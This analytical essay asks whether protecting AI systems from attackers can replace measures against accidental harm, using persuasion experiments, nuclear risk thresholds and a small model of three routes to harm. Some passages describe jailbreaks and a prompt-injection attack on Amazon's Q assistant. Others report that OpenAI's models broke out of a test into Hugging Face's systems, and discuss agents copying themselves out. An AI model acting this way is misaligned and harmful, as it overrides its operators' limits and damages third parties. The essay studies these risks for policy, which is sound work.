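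In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI model or a human, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

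| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half.

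The amount of information seems to explain this. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This correlation rests on only 13 group averages, but it fits the finding that participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

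The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is trivial for any one person, but it would total £147,000 over a million conversations. A fraudster could use the same persuasive skill.

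When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would not give a stranger's political messages that much time. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore show that AI can influence a society on a large scale, not that it has done so. They add that cheap persuasion might help small charities and campaigns compete with richer ones, and that accurate AI could leave people better informed.

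Interventions against mass persuasion are less developed than those for users in distress. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own results suggest that limiting the length and speed of replies could help, although this would make a chatbot less useful to anyone who wanted a full answer. They put more weight on the accuracy of what models say, which depends on the people who build and deploy them. Developers therefore have considerable power, since they can also decide which positions their models argue for. Hardening a model against attack protects this power from outsiders, but the developer still holds it.

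### Individual and societal risk

Suicides involving chatbots are difficult to compare with mass persuasion because they severely harm a few people, while persuasion slightly harms many. The American engineer Chauncey Starr addressed a similar problem by distinguishing individual risk from societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) recounts this distinction and uses his work to criticise the military adoption of AI. In the modern form of the distinction, individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from a hazard in a year, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people.

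Starr illustrated the difference with days of disability. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. If only the total matters, the accidents are equally bad. But someone who values harm from the individual's point of view counts each further day of one person's disability as worse than the last, and will consider the first accident worse. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations put too much weight on the societal scale, and that democracies used a mixture of the societal and individual scales.

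Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people normally accept in ordinary life. He proposed that designers aim much lower, so that errors in their estimates would not take the real risk over the limit. The abstract gives this lower target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million, which do not match because 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷.

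Some people can face a high risk even when the total harm is low. Suppose a medical chatbot with a million users causes one death a year. The average annual risk is one in a million, a hundredth of Starr's upper limit. But if its advice is dangerous only for the 1,000 users who have a particular condition, their risk is one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

Nuclear regulators knew about this problem, because people who live beside a reactor face more danger than everyone else. According to a history by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, its advisory committee proposed in 1980 separate limits for individual and societal risk. The individual limit applied to the most exposed people, presumably those living near the site boundary. The committee also gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once.

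An AI developer has no site boundary and may not know which users are most exposed. They could be people with epilepsy, people prone to psychosis or lonely teenagers, among hundreds of millions of others. An average improvement, such as OpenAI's 65 per cent, could leave some of them no safer.

A limit on individual risk is not enough by itself either. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users faced a 10⁻⁴ annual risk of death from the product, none would exceed Starr's limit, but 80,000 would die every year. At 10⁻⁸, eight would die. Starr was writing about power stations, which mainly endanger people nearby, so he had less reason to consider a single product with users all over the world.

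AI companies have nothing as definite as these thresholds. Every company in Stelling and colleagues' review scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Mass persuasion would be hard to cover with any such threshold, since it may change a country's politics without killing anyone.

### Rules, reports and lawsuits

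Training, filters and testing depend on what developers choose to do. Governments and courts can influence those choices in several ways.

Product rules require or forbid particular features. Age rules do the same for minors, and some laws on companion chatbots include age rules. A product rule might require crisis-line referrals or breaks in long sessions. OpenAI voluntarily introduced or expanded both in 2025. It is unclear whether breaks help, because OpenAI reports only the overall effect of its update.

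Incident reporting requires a company to tell a regulator, or its competitors, when a product has caused harm or nearly done so. Others can then fix the same fault before it hurts anyone. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", because organisations often make such changes only after a disaster. For AI, reporting could also help reveal dangers that nobody has predicted. In Stelling and colleagues' review, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for such dangers. But a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI took roughly a week to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

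Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. The effect of liability on chatbots is not yet clear. OpenAI published its update two months after the Raine family sued. But it had already announced work on emotional distress earlier in the month of the lawsuit, when it launched GPT-5, so the suit may have sped up that work but did not start it.

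Starr's views on reactors help explain when companies need this kind of pressure. In the NRC's account, he argued that a utility could demand more safety than the public would, in order to protect its investment. A serious accident destroys the reactor as well as endangering the neighbours. But he wanted the regulator to set requirements for measures that protected only the public and not the plant, such as a containment building.

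Model weights resemble the plant in this comparison. They are a valuable asset, so a developer has a reason to guard them from theft even if no law requires it. A bad answer to a sick user costs the developer little unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay. This suggests that a company left to itself will invest more readily in security than in some kinds of safety. But a developer also bears only part of the damage if a hostile state obtains its model, so it may spend less on security than its country would like.

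### Does existing law already cover these harms?

Premise 2 is that much harm involves no attack on the system. One reply is that most of these harms are familiar. Dangerous advice is a matter for consumer protection and product liability law, biased decisions for discrimination law, and fraud for the police. On this view, security measures leave no special AI safety problem unsolved.

Much of this is true. The Wan and Raine families have taken their cases to ordinary courts, and US states have sued over harm to ChatGPT users without waiting for Congress to pass a general AI law. A biased program for allocating medical care is unfair for the same reasons as a biased official. Treating every such harm as a new kind of AI risk could even delay a remedy if regulators waited for new powers instead of using the ones they had.

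But premise 2 is about how the harm comes about, not who should deal with it. Someone who says that consumer law covers a dangerous chatbot answer has accepted that no attacker was necessary, so the objection doesn't refute the premise. It is stronger against premise 5, because a policy that neglects safety interventions leaves a smaller gap if other laws already fill part of it.

Liability is suited to harms with an identifiable victim, a record of what happened and a plausible causal link. The Wan family can point to their daughter's messages, but a patient who never receives extra care because a program underestimated her illness may not know that the program exists. Nobody will sue because a chatbot shifted their opinion on a policy by two points. After a catastrophe, compensation may be impossible.

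The word "much" is the hardest part of premise 2 to defend. OpenAI's figures are counts of people at risk, the lawsuits contain allegations, and the persuasion experiments measure a capability. Together with the medical program, they establish that serious harm can happen without an attack on the system, but they don't show how much harm there is in total or that it exceeds the harm stolen models might do.

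### Which harms should count as "safety"?

Researchers also disagree about which harms "safety" should cover. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that safety should begin with the harm AI is already doing to Black and other marginalised people. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. On this account, AI researchers call a danger to everyone a catastrophe, but describe harm to Black people as "bias" and leave it to ethics specialists.

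Silva tested the claim on 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central topic. Eleven per cent of safety papers mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Part of this result follows from the method. Silva used language models to put each paper into one main category based on its title and abstract, and defined safety as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about discrimination would normally fall under ethics. This criticism applies less to another finding, that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

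Others believe that preventing catastrophe should come first. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues would cease to matter if humanity went extinct. In the same year, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Stelling and colleagues argue that other industries made their products safer by learning from accidents, but that this is not possible when an accident is irreversible or global.

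Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on existential risk, partly because they think it draws attention away from how real systems fail. They found that the hazards behind past disasters were often well known beforehand, and that organisations ignored them because of haste, cost or a culture that discouraged people from reporting bad news. If so, a company that handles everyday failures carelessly is unlikely to handle a catastrophic one well. This is a good reason to take present harms seriously, but it does less to justify dismissing future ones. Loss of control is also harder to treat as pure speculation now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

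The companies' frameworks mostly follow the catastrophe view and set thresholds for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva found two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. But Cohere received the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' review, so a broad list of harms does not guarantee firm commitments to prevent them.

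Security appears more able to replace safety when safety is defined narrowly. If safety means only preventing catastrophe, protecting model weights can look like a large part of it, because a stolen frontier model might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Security covers much less if safety also includes preventing harms such as a wrong dose, a missed referral or a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. A government could make its security programme look like a safety programme by adopting the narrower definition.

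## Where the line between safety and security runs

"Safety" and "security" have no agreed meaning, so governments have some freedom to define them. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the British government supported, counted preventing malicious use as part of safety. A month later, the same government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy, the institute limited itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias. The same harms from malicious use had moved from "safety" to "security" within weeks.

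### Direction, intent and interest

One way to draw the line is by the direction of harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from older engineering fields. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure. The same incident can involve first a security failure and then a safety failure, as when an outsider corrupts the data used to train the car's software and the car later crashes.

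Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, defining safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A car that crashes because it can't cope with a sudden downpour has a safety problem, while one that crashes because a hacker disabled its brakes has a security problem, even though a pedestrian might suffer the same injuries in either crash.

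A third criterion, common in politics, is whose interests a measure protects. Safety means protecting individuals, and security means protecting the state. The Center for AI Policy describes a trend towards viewing technology as a form of national power, with American policymakers worried that China will catch up or misuse American advances. Someone with this worry can call protecting model weights "security" and a model's advice to a sick user "safety", whether or not there was an attack. The British institute's new scope fits the intent criterion better, because it includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which mainly harm individuals.

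### Why the methods differ

Lin and colleagues use a simple example to show why accidents and attacks need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number she computes from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares the results. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the total. If Alice sends 4719, the digits add up to 21 and the checksum is 1. If noise turns the 7 into a 2, the digits add up to 16, so Bob gets 6 instead of 1 and knows something went wrong. Real checksums use better rules, but those are public too.

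A forger, Eve, can defeat the check with no special skill. She changes 4719 to 4219, works out the new checksum and sends 6 in place of 1. Bob's check passes. A more elaborate checksum wouldn't help, because Eve can compute any public rule as easily as Alice can. Alice needs a message authentication code instead:

S = MAC(m, k)

The code S depends on the message m and on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob know. Without the key, Eve has to guess, and a guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

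The keyed code also catches random noise, so in this case a security tool does part of a safety tool's job. But it can't repair a garbled message, as some error-correcting codes can, and it doesn't check whether Alice's message was right. If she sends the wrong dose of a medicine, the code confirms that the message came from her and that nobody altered it.

Qi and colleagues describe the difference in terms of loss, a number for how bad an outcome is. Let θ stand for the design of a system, including its safeguards, and x for a situation it might face. L(θ, x) is the loss when that design meets that situation. An engineer concerned with accidents estimates how often each situation occurs, which gives a probability distribution D, and looks for the design with the lowest average loss:

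min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

An engineer concerned with attacks assumes that an adversary chooses the situation from a set A, which contains everything the adversary is able to bring about, and chooses the most damaging one:

min over θ of (max over x in A of L(θ, x))

The two formulas can rank designs differently. Suppose design 1 fails once in a million requests and each failure costs £1 million, while design 2 fails once in a hundred requests and each failure costs £200. The expected loss per request is £1 for design 1 and £2 for design 2, so design 1 is better against accidents. But design 2 is better against an attacker who can trigger either failure at will, because each attack costs £200 instead of £1 million.

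Developers use both approaches in training. To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, they collect examples of such requests and make bad answers to them less likely, which lowers the average loss over those examples. In adversarial training, they search for the inputs that do the most damage and train the model on those.

### How an attacker changes the odds

Averages mislead when someone is looking for the fault. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the route to a one-in-a-million failure might be able to exploit it every time. Suppose an odd string of words makes a chatbot reveal private data, and ordinary users stumble on it once in a million requests. A user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. An attacker who knows the string simply types it in. If the model's answers vary and the string works only half the time, ten attempts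 will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent.

The attacker doesn't even need to know the string in advance. Software could send three million varied requests, and if each had the ordinary one-in-a-million chance of triggering the failure, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Repairs can also do more to prevent accidents than to stop attacks. If a system has ten equally likely faults and the developer fixes nine, accidents fall by 90 per cent, but an attacker who knows the tenth fault is no worse off. In practice the repairs may still slow attackers down, because there are fewer faults left to find. OpenAI estimates that it cut poor answers to people at risk of suicide by 65 per cent. That cut is valuable because most of those people aren't looking for the poor answers that remain. The same cut in a model's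 harmful answers to a determined attacker might achieve very little.

Researchers therefore hold defences against attack to a stricter standard than safety measures. A single successful attack can discredit a defence in a security study, whereas a safety measure that fails occasionally may still be a good one. Qi and colleagues warn against applying the stricter standard to everything. Trained refusals and filters reduce accidental harm, even though attackers can get round them. In earlier research on image recognition, a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped the software cope with ordinary flaws in pictures.

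### Five boundary cases

The table applies the three criteria to five cases. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model ignore its safeguards. The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into material the model will read.

| Case | Direction of harm | Intent | Whose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot as sold | Safety | Security | Safety |
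| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Security, then safety if harm follows | Security, if the user is hostile | Depends on what the model then helps with |
| A web page contains hidden instructions for an AI assistant | Security, then safety | Security | Usually safety |
| A thief steals a model's weights | Security | Security | Security, if the thief serves a hostile state |
| An AI agent attacks a third party without being told to | Safety for its developer, security for the target | Safety, unless the model's own aims count as intent | Depends on the target |

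The theft of weights is the clearest case. If a hostile state steals them, the theft is a security failure by all three criteria. But the criteria may lead to different classifications of what the thief does next. When a criminal uses a stolen model to write fraudulent letters, the system works exactly as he wants and nobody is attacking it any longer. The harm now flows outwards from the system, so by direction of harm the theft was a security failure and the fraud is a safety failure.

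The criteria conflict most over misuse by a paying customer. A fraudster who uses a chatbot means to do harm, but he hasn't attacked the chatbot. Lin and colleagues' account is not quite consistent here. Their definition of security covers attacks on the system, which would exclude the fraudster, yet they list preventing deliberate misuse, such as generating disinformation, among the tasks of security. Qi and colleagues say that malicious use directly opposes the aim of safety, but that preventing it also takes security work. A determined fraudster who meets a refusal will probably rephrase the request, and may soon try to jailbreak the model. The refusal is a safety intervention because its purpose is to protect the fraudster's victims, but making it hold against someone who keeps trying requires security methods.

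Researchers disagree about how much jailbreaks matter. Critics have said they do no harm because the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard is supposed to hold, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then says. They also argue that studying the problem while the consequences are modest prepares developers for more powerful models. This second argument was reasonable in 2024 and has become more urgent as models have become better at helping with cyberattacks.

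Jailbreaks also show that the intent criterion is hard to apply in practice. The developer sees only the text a user types, and a novelist and a poisoner might type the same message. People also sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. The distinction can still affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if it had no safeguards at all, but might not if the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

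Hidden instructions are easier to classify, because someone must have put them there. An employee might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page, unaware that it contains invisible instructions to send the employee's files elsewhere. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, in which injected instructions could produce a link that sent the conversation to an attacker if the user clicked on it. This is a security failure by the criteria of both direction and intent. It would usually be a safety failure by the interest criterion, since the victim is a private person, but that seems wrong for what is plainly a hack.

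The hardest case is an agent that attacks someone else on its own initiative, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Judged by direction of harm, the break-in was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. Judged by intent, the answer depends on whether a model can be an adversary. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem, and the attackers they list are all people or organisations. But they would presumably call the same break-in a security matter if an OpenAI employee had ordered it, even if the agent had run the same commands. The interest criterion does not obviously cover Hugging Face, which is neither a person nor a state.

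*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, has the same difficulty. The lawyer defines security as protecting AI from malicious people, but then includes stopping AI agents from copying themselves out of the company. The inconsistency is understandable, because such an agent resembles an intruder in the way that matters most to engineers. Whether or not it has intentions in any deeper sense, an agent that tries many ways round a restriction can find a rare fault as surely as a human attacker would, so its developer can't rely on the fault being rare in ordinary use.

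### Do the blurred cases make the line useless?

The lawyer anticipates several objections to drawing any line between safety and security. Engineers often work on both together, and making a model more robust can serve both. Rigid categories can divide people into groups that don't talk to each other, and another set of definitions may add to the confusion.

The worry about divided groups has some basis. Qi and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation programme on safe AI that excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded separately. This division works only if both kinds of research are funded. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", none of the five in a discussion of AI security problems. Word counts are a crude measure,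 but a reader of that report would learn little about how well the models resisted attacks.

Ignoring the distinction also causes problems. The lawyer reports that many policymakers had never heard of research into how models work internally, and thought of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims people intend, as "some sort of security ideal". The post also describes regulators who treat testing with hostile inputs purely as a security matter, even when it is meant to prevent harm to people. This is one person's experience, but it is the confusion one would expect if officials used "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

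The best reply to the objection is that some cases are clear even though others are not. If Bowen Wan's parents are right about what happened, her death counts as a safety failure on all three criteria, because the harm came from the system, nobody intended it and the victim was a private person. The theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service counts as a security failure on all three. Critics of substitution can rely on these two cases without deciding whether a jailbreak is a safety failure or a security failure.

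That reply is incomplete because misuse is too important to treat as an exception. Premise 2 relies partly on harm from people the developer allows to use the system. Someone who draws the line by intent can count stopping those users as security, and so argue that security prevents far more harm than the premise allows. But this changes only the label, since stopping those users still takes safeguards rather than encrypted weights, and a government still has to require or fund those safeguards.

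For policy, matching each measure to a threat is more useful than sorting incidents into safety and security. Qi and colleagues advise developers to state their threat model explicitly when they test their models. That statement should include whether the source of harm will adapt to the defence. A patient asking about a medicine won't adapt, but a fraudster will, and a capable AI agent might. Sampling ordinary conversations may be an adequate test for the patient, but for the other two, developers should search for the worst case.

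### Languages with one word for both

English makes the distinction easier to express than many languages do. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues (2020) report in *Lost in Translation* that four of the six official languages of the United Nations have a single word for the two. The history of nuclear cooperation suggests that the distinction is more than a quirk of English. When the United States considered sharing nuclear technology with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because information about security could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Qi and colleagues conclude that negotiators had to specify which they meant, especially in translation.

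Translation often made it difficult to distinguish safety from security. Donnelly and colleagues, who work on nuclear security, say that meetings "often grind to a halt" as participants struggle to understand or explain what nuclear security is. Interpreters commonly add an adjective, translating safety as "radiation" safety and security as "physical" safety. Neither phrase refers to accidents or malice, and a newcomer might infer that security has nothing to do with radiation. Even specialists mix up the terms. Surchina, a Russian diplomat, wrote in an English-language article that nuclear safety implies protecting nuclear materials and facilities, which is closer to what English speakers usually mean by nuclear security. The European Leadership Network (2025) noted, while discussing how to translate "nuclear failsafe" into Chinese, that the Russian version, which contains *bezopasnost*,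 translates back into English as a kind of "security system".

Donnelly and colleagues think these problems affected policy. They say that translating security as "physical protection" may encourage officials to concentrate on guards, gates and guns and neglect insiders and the accounting of nuclear material. They also describe bodies long responsible for safety that were given security as an afterthought, without the authority to impose requirements on the organisations involved. Their evidence is professional experience rather than measurements, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from language and how much from ordinary bureaucratic neglect.

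They suggest replacing "security" where possible with a description, such as "protection against malicious acts", which can preserve the distinction in languages that use one word for both safety and security. AI negotiators may need to do the same. Qi and colleagues imagine the United States proposing an "AI safety" agreement that includes security, and surprising countries that expected the two to be separate, as they had been in other fields. Naming the theft of model weights, misuse by customers and dangerous advice to users in the agreement would make that misunderstanding less likely.

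## Substitutes, complements and conflicts

Negotiators who name these problems separately still have to decide how much effort each deserves and whether progress on one justifies doing less about another.

Economists analyze such choices using marginal benefit, the extra good that a little more of something would do. Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal benefit of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. A ferry and a bridge across the same river are substitutes because a second ferry is worth less once there is a bridge. A bridge and a road to the riverbank are complements because the road is worth more once there is a bridge. If the bridge makes no difference to the value of a school on the near bank, the bridge and the school are independent.

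Substitution comes in degrees. A bridge reduces the need for a ferry, but the ferry may still be useful while engineers repair the bridge. The bridge would replace the ferry entirely only if it made the ferry's marginal benefit so small that nobody would pay for it. So even if security hardening and safety interventions were substitutes, a government might still need both.

### Replacing a function or competing for a budget

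Measures that do quite different jobs can still compete for the same money and staff. If a company moves ten engineers from testing safeguards to protecting model weights, it does less testing but still needs as much as before.

The two situations call for different justifications. A minister who protects the weights because the budget covers only one programme has accepted a trade-off, and critics can ask whether the choice was right. If the minister says instead that chatbots need less attention now that the weights are protected, that is a factual claim about how one measure affects the need for another, and it could be false even if the spending decision was sensible.

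### A model with three routes to harm

A small model shows when the factual claim is true. Suppose that AI harms people by three routes, and that each would cause 100 units of harm a year if nobody did anything. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the values of 0.9 below are not estimates of how well any real measure works. The model has three variables, each between 0 and 1:

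- **s** is the share of theft that security hardening prevents.
- **y** is the share of harm that safeguards stop when people use the developer's product.
- **r** is the share of harm that tamper resistance stops after a thief has the weights.

**Harm without an attacker** includes dangerous advice to an ordinary user. Only safeguards affect it:

H = 100(1 − y)

If safeguards stop 90 per cent of this harm, 10 units remain. Raising s from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because nobody was trying to steal the model.

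**Harm by criminals** comes from people who will use either the product or leaked weights, whichever works. The developer stops them only if its safeguards hold on the product and its hardening keeps the weights from leaking:

H = 100(1 − sy)

When both measures are at 0.9, they succeed together 81 per cent of the time, and 19 units of harm remain. If s is 0, all 100 units remain whatever y is, because the criminals can ignore the product and use the leaked weights.

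**Harm by a state thief** requires the state to steal the weights and then to overcome any tamper resistance:

H = 100(1 − s)(1 − r)

Either measure alone at 0.9 leaves 10 units. With both at 0.9, one unit remains.

The cross-derivative is the mathematical test for substitutes and complements. It measures how the effect of one variable changes as another increases:

- Without an attacker, ∂²H/∂s∂y = 0.
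- For criminals, ∂²H/∂s∂y = −100.
- For a state thief, ∂²H/∂s∂r = +100.

H is harm, so a negative sign means that each measure prevents more harm when there is more of the other, which makes the measures complements. Raising s by 0.1 prevents five units of harm by criminals when y is 0.5, but nine when y is 0.9. A positive sign means that the measures are substitutes. Raising s by 0.1 prevents ten units of harm by the state thief when there is no tamper resistance, but only one when r is 0.9. Zero means that more of one measure does not change the benefit of the other.

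The table shows what remains under four policies when there is no tamper resistance.

| Policy | No attacker | Criminals | State thief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Hardening only (s = 0.9) | 100 | 100 | 10 | 210 |
| Safeguards only (y = 0.9) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 210 |
| Both | 10 | 19 | 10 | 39 |

Hardening alone and safeguards alone leave the same total harm, but the harm falls on different people. Under hardening alone, ordinary users suffer 100 units and the state thief's victims suffer 10. Safeguards alone reverse those figures. A patient who asks a chatbot about her medicines would therefore be better off with safeguards, while the operator of a power grid that the foreign state wants to attack would be better off with hardening. The total also doesn't distinguish individual from societal risk, since 100 units might be one death or a small loss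 to each of a million people.

Each measure alone removes 90 units of harm, but together they remove 261, which is 81 more than the sum of their separate effects. All 81 extra units come from stopping the criminals, who can use the other way in if the developer closes only one.

The model also shows what goes wrong when a regulator accepts one measure in place of the other. Suppose a developer has strong security (s = 0.9) and mediocre safeguards (y = 0.5). It improves its safeguards until y reaches 0.9, and in response the regulator lets it relax its security until s falls to 0.5. Criminals do 55 units of harm before and after, although they would have done only 19 if security had stayed at 0.9. Harm to ordinary users falls from 50 units to 10, but harm by the state thief rises from 10 to 50, so total harm stays at 115.

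### When the money runs out

A limited budget forces a choice between measures, but it doesn't change the signs of the cross-derivatives. Suppose that £1 million buys 0.1 of either s or y, and that a government has £10 million. Spending it all on one measure leaves 200 units of harm, while dividing it equally leaves 175. Real measures usually cost more to improve as they approach perfection, which would make dividing the money even more attractive.

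This result depends on the three routes being equally dangerous. If the state thief could cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, spending the whole budget on hardening would leave 200 units of harm, while dividing it equally would leave 625. A government that believed those figures would have a good reason to put security first, because the state thief would be such a large threat. Hardening would still not protect ordinary users, who would suffer their full 100 units.

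### What the model assumes

A critic could object that the model assumes its own conclusion, because the formula for harm without an attacker leaves hardening out. The objection is fair as far as it goes. The formula encodes the claim that a user's conversation with a working chatbot is authorised throughout, and someone who rejects the claim should change the formula. Suppose that the logs a company keeps to catch intruders also help it to notice users in distress, so that complete hardening would prevent a tenth of this harm:

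H = 100(1 − y)(1 − 0.1s)

The cross-derivative is now +10, so hardening and safeguards are weak substitutes on this route. But hardening alone at 0.9 leaves 91 units, while safeguards alone at 0.9 leave 10. With this much overlap, premise 3 holds mostly but not strictly. The overlap would have to be many times larger to justify cutting safeguards.

The formula for criminals assumes that leaked weights come without working safeguards. If a developer could make the weights resist tampering, a leak would matter less. In the formula, s would then become s + r − sr, the chance that at least one of hardening and tamper resistance works. With no hardening, and with y and r both at 0.9, criminals would do 19 units of harm instead of 100. In this case, a safety intervention could provide much of the protection of a security measure. Whether it would in practice depends on how close r is to zero for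 real models. A rival state that stole even a perfectly tamper-resistant model would still gain the benefit of its expensive training, so the owner would have other reasons to guard it.

Multiplying (1 − s) by (1 − r) also assumes that the two barriers fail independently, which seems optimistic. A state with the skill to break into a well-defended company probably also employs people who can retrain a tamper-resistant model. If the tenth of attempts that get past the hardening all come from such states, tamper resistance may stop none of them, and 10 units of harm would remain instead of one.

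Finally, the model uses one value of s for every thief and one value of y for every user. In reality, a company might keep out most criminals but few intelligence services, and safeguards that help a person in distress may not hinder a fraudster. Criminals may also have access to an open-weight model almost as good as the company's, in which case s is effectively zero for them, however well the company protects its weights.

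### Four relations from safety engineering

Engineers who build railways, chemical plants and medical implants have studied the same problem for longer. They ask how a measure against accidents affects a measure against attacks, and they allow for a possibility that the three-route model leaves out, that one measure makes the other's problem worse. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. They distinguish four relations, which they take from an earlier survey:

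- **Independence**: safety and security have no effect on each other.
- **Conditional dependence**: one requires the other.
- **Mutual reinforcement**: measures for one also help the other.
- **Antagonism**: measures for one conflict with the other.

Their running example is a locked door, which can keep a burglar out but may also stop people inside from escaping a fire.

Kolb and colleagues also define the relations more precisely, using fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to its possible causes. Any one cause under an OR-gate is enough to produce the outcome, while all the causes under an AND-gate have to occur. An attack tree maps an attacker's steps in the same way. The definitions of the relations apply to unwanted events, such as "the lock fails" or "the burglar gets in".

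Event B is conditionally dependent on event A if A always brings B about. Events A and B typically reinforce each other when an AND-gate joins them, so that neither does damage without the other. They are antagonistic with respect to some condition if at least one of them happens whichever way the condition turns out, as with the fire and the burglar. Independence has a statistical part:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

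This means that learning whether A has happened tells an engineer nothing about whether B has.

These terms don't match the economic ones, which could mislead someone who moves between the two fields. The state thief's route has an AND-gate, because harm requires both a theft and a failure of tamper resistance. By the fault-tree definition, those failures reinforce each other, yet the two measures that prevent them are substitutes. The criminals' route has an OR-gate, because either a weak safeguard or a leak is enough, and there the measures are complements. The failures on the state thief's route are statistically independent in the model, but the measures that prevent them aren't economically independent, because more of one lowers the benefit of the other. Kolb and colleagues noticed a related problem, so they also require that independent events not reinforce each other.

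Antagonism, which corresponds to neither economic term, would appear in the model as added harm that rises with one of the measures. If complete hardening added 20 units of harm, for example by preventing outside researchers from finding faults, hardening at 0.9 would add 18 units and raise the total under hardening alone from 210 to 228.

Engineering offers AI developers useful concepts here but no finished method. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood". None of the 14 methods had introduced a new way to represent it or to measure the trade-offs, and few of the published examples went beyond small systems. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a later review of 213 publications, found that researchers had concentrated on cases where safety and security impair each other and had scarcely analysed cases where they help each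 other. They had also studied the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse. Engineers have more reason to write about a conflict than about two measures that work well together, so this focus does not show that conflicts are more common. They have even less reason to write about independent measures, so the documented cases mostly illustrate the other three relations.

### Antagonism: Germanwings flight 9525

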